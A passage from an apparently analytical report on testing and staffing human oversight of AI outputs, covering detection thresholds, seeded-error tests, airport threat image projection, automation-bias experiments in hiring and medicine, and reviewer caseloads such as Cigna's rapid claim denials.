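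Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong, and that overseers review all of them with the same two rates. They correct 140 of the 200 errors and miss 60. They also override 980 of the 9,800 correct outputs. With m and h again standing for the harm from a missed error and from a false override, their work reduces total harm only when

140 × m > 980 × h

A missed error therefore has to be more than seven times as harmful as a false override. Missing a wrong insulin dose may well be, if the false override only leads to a second blood test.

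The figure of seven is uncertain. The 95% interval for F runs from about 0.07 to 0.14. The ratio would have to exceed 12 if both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, but a ratio of about four would be enough at the favourable ends.

Overseers can also do better without becoming any more perceptive. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to find the best threshold from the frequency of the thing to be detected, the sensitivity and the costs. For an overseer, with p as the share of wrong outputs, it is

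c\* = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × h/m ]

If a missed error does seven times as much harm as a false override, c\* is about 1.08, well above her 0.38. At that threshold overseers would catch only 86 errors a day, but they would overturn about 230 correct outputs instead of 980. Their work would then clearly do more good than harm, whereas at the present threshold the two are about equal. The present threshold would be best if a missed error did about 25 times as much harm as a false override. Managers who demand that staff catch more errors may therefore be setting the wrong goal.

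This calculation treats every missed error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Medical exams have had the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites data from one medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams fail candidates who make certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. A test of AI oversight could do the same, for example by failing any doctor who lets a lethal dose through.

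### What the override rate hides

Managers can get the override rate, the share of all outputs that overseers override, from the logs that AESIA recommends. Because they don't need to know which outputs were wrong, the rate is easy to collect but nearly useless by itself. The table compares the overseer in the test with two people who judged the same 400 outputs without thinking about them.

| | Wrong outputs overridden, of 40 | Correct outputs overridden, of 360 | Override rate | Right in the end |
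|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer in the test | 28 | 36 | 16% | 88% |
| Someone who overrides at random | 6 | 58 | 16% | 77% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The random overrider has the same override rate as the real overseer. The person who approves everything has higher overall accuracy than the real overseer, because 90% of the outputs were correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends finding out before a test how well people could score with the strategy that takes the least effort. Here that strategy is to click "approve" 400 times, which would meet any accuracy pass mark below 90%.

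A change in the override rate is no easier to interpret. In the daily example, overseers override 1,120 outputs, or 11.2%, and only one override in eight is right. If developers halved the system's errors and the overseers kept the same two rates, the override rate would fall only to 10.6%, so a manager watching it would barely notice the improvement.

The detection rate can mislead too. Suppose a new screen design raises it from 70% to 85% but also raises the false override rate from 10% to 22%. d′ is still 1.81, so the new design has only made people more suspicious. Each day they catch 30 more errors but also overturn nearly 1,200 more correct outputs. For this reason, Benk and Miller (2026) argue for analysing how a design alters people's thresholds.

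Inspectors should ask for the raw counts as well as the scores. If a reviewer approves everything, both of her override rates are zero and d′ is undefined, because z(0) is infinite. A common fix adds half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total. In this test, that fix gives a reviewer who approved everything without doing any work a d′ of about 0.7.

### Fake bombs at the airport

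Airports have long used seeded errors. Real bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener may never see one, so many airports use threat image projection. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it, so the planted threat doesn't compromise the check on the real bag. This largely answers AESIA's worry about live use in this setting. At many European airports, a screener who finds too few fakes has to retrain and pass a test before she can screen bags again.

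*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how far such scores can be trusted. It covers about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers first asked how many fakes it takes to compare screeners reliably. They used a scale on which 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. About 100 fakes were enough to reach 0.7, unless screeners found nearly all of them. Where a score has consequences for the individual, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 fakes on average.

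They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. Over the whole period, a reliability of 0.7 corresponded to an average of 125 fakes, so for 40 fakes k = 40/125 = 0.32 and r₂ is about 0.43. If AI overseers differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, an employer's ranking of them on 40 seeded errors would mostly reflect luck.

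Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding fakes were also better at finding real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Seeded errors are therefore good for comparing people and following a trend, but they overstate how many real errors people catch.

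Some of the fakes are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third showed a badly placed item or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of bags. An absurd error in a benefits file would be just as easy to spot, so it is better to reuse mistakes that the AI system has made.

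The airport system also had no usable figures for false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for innocent reasons such as a large bottle of water. Tests of AI overseers can avoid this gap if someone checks in advance which outputs are correct.

### Stop drills and timing tests

Seeded errors test only one part of an overseer's job, which is detecting errors. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the AI than either the person or the AI would alone. A drill is the obvious way to test a takeover. Testing joint performance requires comparing the pair's results with those of people working without the AI and those of the AI by itself.

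In a stop drill, a tester triggers a fault in a copy of the system without telling the overseer when. The tester records whether the overseer notices the fault, whether she finds the stop function, and whether the system reaches a safe state. The drill should continue after the stop. AESIA wants deactivation to be paired with a continuity plan, and a benefits agency fails the drill if it can switch off its model but then cannot pay anyone.

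A timing test compares how long the overseer takes to act with how long she has. Suppose a faulty warehouse robot will reach a walkway 12 seconds after the first warning unless it is stopped. On average, the safety operator takes four seconds to notice the warning and three to decide, and the robot takes two to brake, which leaves three seconds to spare. But if she takes eight seconds to notice in one drill out of ten, the total is 13 seconds and the robot reaches the walkway. The slowest drills therefore matter more than the average. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, according to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 60 km/h, a car travels about three metres in that time. A timing test would have shown that the warning came too late to be useful.

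Organisations also tend to run too few drills to learn much from a clean record. An operator who fails one time in 20 has a 36% chance of completing 20 drills without a mistake. It takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an operator succeeds more than 95% of the time.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All these scores depend on the inspector knowing which outputs are wrong. That is a reasonable assumption for an insulin dose or a misread bank statement, but much less so for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer should object if the standard requires at least 80%, but the list may be fair if the standard requires only that the seven best-qualified people get interviews. The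 provider may have chosen one of these standards, but it is unclear whether its choice binds the deployer's overseer. Until that is settled, nobody can say whether an overseer who accepted the list was biased towards the AI or made the right decision.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that a test of unfairness detection needs a chosen standard. The deployer should therefore fix and publish its standard before the test, so that it can't pick the one that gives its staff the best results. Alternatively, the test could use only cases on which several independent experts agree. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the hard cases, where human judgement is supposed to matter most, so the results will overstate how well overseers detect unfairness. For those cases, reporting how often overseers and experts disagree would be more honest than counting every disagreement as an error.

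### Overseers who know about the test

People may work more carefully when they know that someone is testing them. The screeners in the airport study knew about the fake threats. Airports want this extra care because people are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and regular fakes help keep them alert. But an agency that plants errors only during inspection week will measure alertness that disappears the week after. It would do better to plant a few errors throughout the year and tell staff that it does so, but not when.

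The frequency of errors affects people in a similar way. In the baggage-screening experiments that Sterchi and colleagues review, people raised fewer alarms, both correct and false, when targets were rare. In the test the overseer above took, 10% of the outputs were wrong, compared with 2% in daily use. On an ordinary day, she and her colleagues would therefore probably correct fewer than 140 errors and overturn fewer than 980 correct outputs. A test with a 2% error rate would be more realistic, but it would need 2,000 outputs to include 40 errors.

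Planted errors can also distort reviewers' judgement. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no fake. A claims officer might similarly treat every oddity in a file as a probable test. Airports counter this with covert tests that use real objects. For AI systems, a second reviewer could independently re-examine a random sample of ordinary cases, which contain no planted errors.

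Planting errors in live work is also riskier in a benefits office than at an airport. If an officer fails to catch a false flag planted on a real claimant, that person may lose her benefits. The agency could use invented claimants instead, as long as the software stops each planted case before it triggers a payment or a letter.

### Results that do not transfer

A good test result in one setting may be a poor predictor of performance in another. Langer and colleagues point out that supervising a self-driving car takes sustained attention, whereas overseeing a hiring tool may require training in ethical reasoning. *Measuring the Human Contribution* cites research on performance tests which found that, even within one profession, success at one task only weakly predicts success at another. A test should therefore include many kinds of cases.

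A software update can also invalidate an old test result. Suppose that of the 200 daily errors in the example, 100 are obvious and overseers catch 95 of them, while 100 are subtle and they catch 45, which gives the overall detection rate of 70%. An update then removes all the obvious errors. The system has improved and the overseers are as good as before, but their detection rate falls to 45%. If they still overturn 10% of correct outputs, they now correct 45 errors a day and overturn 990 correct outputs. For oversight to break even, a missed error would have to do 22 times as much harm as a false override, up from seven times before the update.

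Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test, and the later version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, again lists this among the difficulties. It makes more sense to repeat the test whenever the model, the staff or the workload changes substantially than to test once a year. A yearly test would be easy to administer, but an update in February could go untested until December. Repeating the test after some months without changes also makes sense, because Spatola found that people rely more on an AI as they get used to it.

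The provider can test whether typical users understand its screen and whether the stop function works, but it cannot do all of the testing because it does not know how many cases an employer will give each recruiter. The provider's laboratory results should therefore not count as evidence about the deployer's staff, who may have 24 seconds for a decision that laboratory volunteers had ten minutes to make.

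## How well do people catch AI errors, and what helps?

People catch most AI errors when they can check the output against something in front of them. They catch far fewer when checking takes specialist knowledge or when the output looks well supported. Researchers have tested several remedies with mixed results, and some kinds of explanation make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Why monitoring is hard

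The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get for the rare, difficult situations left to them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

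She also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Even highly motivated people stop watching effectively after about half an hour if what they are watching barely changes. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, according to The Parliament Magazine.

Automation bias can lead even an alert reviewer to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation although the evidence against it is on her screen. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both mistakes largely to attention, since people check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their time. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

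Survey researchers have seen a similar problem among clerks who check codes that someone else has already assigned. *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the explanations from that research to AI: people save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume that a suggestion follows some logic even when it is wrong. People can also trust an AI too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they may avoid it even if it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both excessive and insufficient trust.

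### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked an applicant who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

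About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned everyone who got the biased grades that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

Participants followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This small influence still changed the overall outcome. Participants who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the biased AI turned it into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove participants' bias by nationality.

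Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they often preferred applicants who suited their own tastes. So the overseers failed to stop the biased AI and brought their own biases to the fair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and that they lacked guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

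In an American experiment, people agreed much more closely with a biased AI. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to pick three of five candidates to interview for each job, with four minutes per job. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

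In Kyra Wilson's hiring experiment, participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white candidates when they had no AI or when the AI recommended both groups equally. When the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, they favoured those candidates about as often. They followed subtler bias even more closely, favouring white candidates in 75% of cases when the AI recommended them for well-paid jobs in about 74%. Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious, but the most obvious bias in her experiment lowered agreement only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often shifted towards them.

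The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the gap between 55% and 90%. The European professionals saw a table of each applicant's traits and had just written down which traits they preferred, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI. The Americans had to choose quickly between equally good candidates, and the AI's recommendation gave them an easy way to decide. The bias was hard to prove from a single case, like the age pattern in DWP's advances model.

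### When correcting takes effort

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten figures, but only the last seven counted, four of which were wrong. Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

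Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections than those who only had to click. They caught a smaller share of the errors, but they also overrode a smaller share of the correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to override, but not less accurate overall. A benefits agency that demands a written justification only for rejected flags should expect the same reluctance.

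How often workers caught an error depended far more on the type of error than on the extra typing. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

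Workers who had expressed sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also overturned more correct figures. The experiment did not make anyone more sceptical, so other differences between the sceptical workers and the others could explain this result, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey. Workers whose first three figures were all wrong later performed about the same as those whose first three were all correct. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article reports a similar result from another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds.

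### Doctors who consult language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, each diagnosed six fictional patients. They could choose to consult diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

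Doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

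An experiment with skin doctors gives a fuller picture because it recorded each doctor's opinion before and after the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, saw the assistant's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also show what happened when the assistant was wrong:

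| | Assistant right (644 decisions) | Assistant wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing its answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors gained 104 correct answers where the assistant was right and lost 17 where it was wrong. Their average accuracy rose, but a hospital that looked only at that figure would miss that they had become worse at catching the assistant's errors. They lost more than a third of the correct answers that could have contradicted it. If they had accepted everything it proposed, they would have been right 87.5% of the time.

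Earlier research had found the same result. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear or be arrested again. People who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the score alone and could not tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that oversight can introduce errors and bias. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate.

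Later trials have confirmed part of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors gained more from GPT-4 in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), where it compared its own assessment with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, which was clearly better than the 75% scored with ordinary reference works and not significantly worse than the AI alone. Newer experiments have also begun to separate out the cases in which the AI is wrong, which matter most for oversight.

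### Do overseers lose the skill they need?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer practised. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, when they were used to working with AI. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

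A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last rates were practically the same. The six experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

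The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margins of error allow for a drop of roughly five percentage points in either group, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Learning with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with the software performed better in later examinations, though the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. Hospitals could check for lost skill by having doctors work without the software at regular intervals and comparing the results, which would also give the doctors practice.

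### When people do correct the AI

The skin doctors resisted the assistant's wrong answers much better when none of its sources seemed to support them. When a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the numbers are small and the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have read its sources more favorably.

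Child protection staff in Allegheny County, whose overrides Green treats as an exception, had a similar advantage. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they did not have to judge the county screening tool's risk scores by how plausible they looked. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault had caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families, and that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases.

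In both cases people had independent information that contradicted the output, and they could use it without much extra work. The same was true of the online workers who compared a number with the table above it, which is why they caught most garbled digits. Conversely, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to verify.

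Expertise helps for the same reason, because a specialist already knows some of the contradicting evidence. The review reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But they also have more to gain from correct ones, so the staff who benefit most from an AI tend to be poorly suited to oversee it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

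### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer pulls people towards it, one possible remedy is to have them commit to their own answer first. Everett and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. One group consulted the AI from the start, while the other wrote down their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored about nine points higher.

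This does not refute the remedy, because the AI was very good and doctors in the trial did better by agreeing with it. The researchers planted no errors in its answers, so they could not see whether doctors who had already committed to an answer were better at rejecting a bad one from the AI. The AI's opinion was also not fully independent. It received the doctor's assessment with the case, and the researchers saw signs that its answers leaned towards that assessment, even though it was told to analyse the case independently. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should therefore withhold the person's answer from the AI as well.

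The dermatologists all answered before they saw the AI's answer, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. Answering first is still useful because it records what the person originally thought, which made it possible to count those 17 cases.

### Explanations and citations

People often expect an explanation to expose a mistake in the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some received only a diagnosis, some a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning. A control group worked without AI.

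Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a bare diagnosis. The list of five possible diagnoses barely improved accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the list agreed with its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. This is surprising because doctors draw up such lists to keep other possibilities in mind. Perhaps radiologists trusted the list more because it gave reasons, as a careful colleague would.

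Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The benefit of the reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this left fewer cases and less room for the format to matter. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and about as often when it came without, so the reasoning seems to have helped them use good advice more than it helped them catch bad advice.

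Other experiments support this reading. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a systematically biased AI made doctors less accurate, and images showing what the AI had relied on did not restore their accuracy. In the study of rare blood diseases, biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit of AI, and adding reasoning to the suggestions did not restore it. Citations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

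So an explanation is most useful if it gives the overseer something to check. A link to the exact passage in a guideline could do that, provided she has time to open it. Software could also test whether the passage supports the answer before showing it. The skin doctors judged that only about 61% of the cited sources supported the answers.

### Showing how reliable an answer is

If people can't tell which outputs are doubtful, the system could mark them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received training in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.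 The rating was an average of scores from three other language models.

Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The result is still among the better ones for any remedy, because doctors could use the signals to decide where to look without having to distrust everything.

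Its main weakness is that the three models may share ChatGPT's mistakes. The models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may be worse at spotting one that language models commonly make, and a wrong answer would then be shown with a green light. A hospital should test such a signal on real errors before doctors learn to rely on it.

### Training

In the trial in Pakistan, doctors could still be misled by bad AI advice after 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not measure whether the training helped.

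Wilson and colleagues tried something close to the bias training that many employers use. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. These participants appeared to choose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. They also seemed to choose Asian candidates for low-paid jobs less often. This evidence does not justify employers paying for such a test.

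Training reviewers in the subject may help more than warning them about AI. The workers who checked emissions figures failed mainly on errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, which general scepticism would not have taught them. Beck and colleagues did not test this, but an employer could, by giving half of its reviewers an extra lesson on the rules they most often get wrong.

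### A second reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading in 105,934 women. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), so the lighter workload does not seem to have increased the number of dangerous cancers missed. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

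MASAI is the strongest evidence here that people and AI can work well together in ordinary practice. It is weaker evidence that adding a second person helps correct AI errors, because it compared whole screening arrangements and did not count how often radiologists corrected the AI. The result even suggests that second readers could spend much of their time on something else. For tasks where the AI is less reliable, a second person may still be worthwhile if she forms her opinion without seeing the AI's output or her colleague's opinion.

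### Accountability and workload

Holding people accountable can make them more careful, depending on what they are accountable for. In a laboratory flight task in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than others. Beck and colleagues tried money instead, offering half of their workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. This may be because the sum was small and few could expect to win it, or because the workers were already doing their best.

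Accountability to an employer can work against the people oversight should protect. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A recruiter judged only on how quickly she fills vacancies has little reason to question an AI that fills them quickly. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible because a recruiter cannot know what she has to answer for without such data, but the study did not test the recommendation.

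Evidence on workload is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time. In their own experiment, workers who spent longer on the task caught more errors, but also overturned more correct figures, once the researchers accounted for age, attitudes and other factors. Without that adjustment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. The researchers did not assign workers to be fast or slow, so the careful ones may simply have taken longer. Reducing the workload too far can also create Bainbridge's problem of vigilance, where an overseer who waits all day for one alarm has trouble staying alert.

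### Do laboratory results hold at work?

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a normal working day. In Pakistan, the participants who received flawed suggestions had a planted error in half of their cases. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven figures that counted contained one. As with the airport tests, overseers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in daily work.

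On the other hand, a doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and will see some patients again if the diagnosis was wrong. A recruiter can call an applicant. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from a Berlin research institute, describes how bank staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated credit scores, and argues that unclear cases need human judgement. That may well be right, but describing how people cooperate doesn't show how many errors they catch.

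Results can change a lot outside a controlled trial, as they did in colonoscopy. In one randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez, detection software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the Norwegian clinics, which used a somewhat different measure and saw different patients, the software helped less experienced doctors but had no significant effect on experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues note that other recent studies of everyday practice have also cast doubt on the benefit. MASAI, by contrast, ran within Sweden's normal breast screening programme and found a clear gain.

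The AI systems change quickly too. Several of the medical trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform, so doctors today may face rarer errors that are harder to recognise.

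## How much human time does review take, and when is it too slow?

An overseer cannot catch an error in a case she has no time to open. She may lack time because the system produces more outputs than the staff can read, or because each output takes effect before anyone can react. Hiring more people helps when there are too many outputs to read, but does little when they take effect too quickly.

### Staffing 10,000 reviews a day

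The system described earlier produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 at three minutes each takes 500 hours. An overseer with six productive hours a day can review 120 cases, so the organisation needs 84 overseers at work every day. It would have to employ about 100 to cover holidays and illness.

The result depends heavily on the three-minute figure. The same work would take 556 overseers at the 20 minutes the benefits officer needed to read a file properly, and 12 at the recruiter's 24 seconds per applicant.

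Eighty-four overseers also have a combined total of only four spare hours a day. If 11,000 outputs arrive one day, they end it with 46 hours of unfinished work, which would take more than two working weeks to clear at the normal pace. They will probably start to hurry their reviews.

The organisation could instead review only the 1,000 outputs most likely to be wrong, which takes 50 hours and nine overseers. Suppose this riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors, and overseers still catch 70% of the errors they see and overturn 10% of the correct outputs:

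| | Review everything | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers needed | 84 | 9 |
| Errors corrected, of 200 | 140 | 84 |
| Errors that remain | 60 | 116 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 980 | 88 |

The organisation misses 56 corrections a day but needs 75 fewer overseers. Each of those corrections would have taken about eight hours of review, compared with 36 minutes for each correction in the riskiest tenth.

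The extra overseers would also have overturned 892 correct outputs to correct 56 errors among the 9,000 outside the riskiest tenth. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 16 times as much harm as a needless override. In the riskiest tenth, review is worthwhile even if the two mistakes are about equally harmful. So unless missed errors are much more harmful than needless overrides, reviewing everything could be worse than reviewing only the riskiest tenth, even if the extra overseers worked for free.

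The weakness of selective review is that nobody opens the files containing the other 80 errors. If the risk ranking works badly for one group of people, most of the errors about them may be in those files. The ranking can also get worse without anyone noticing. If the riskiest tenth came to hold only 30% of the errors, the nine overseers would correct 42 a day instead of 84, and their managers might take the drop as a sign that the system had improved.

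Checking a random sample of the unreviewed outputs would reveal this. Two more overseers could check 200 outputs a day, or 4,000 in a month of 20 working days. Those 4,000 would contain about 36 errors if the ranking still worked and about 62 if it had slipped to 30%. DWP's control cases could serve as such a sample for benefit advances.

### Caseloads in insurance and benefits

The best-documented caseload is that of the American health insurer Cigna. Its PXDX system is a fairly simple algorithm that compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that do not match go to a company doctor to be denied. According to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of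 work, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending three minutes on each claim would have required about 25 doctors working full-time. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials at once.

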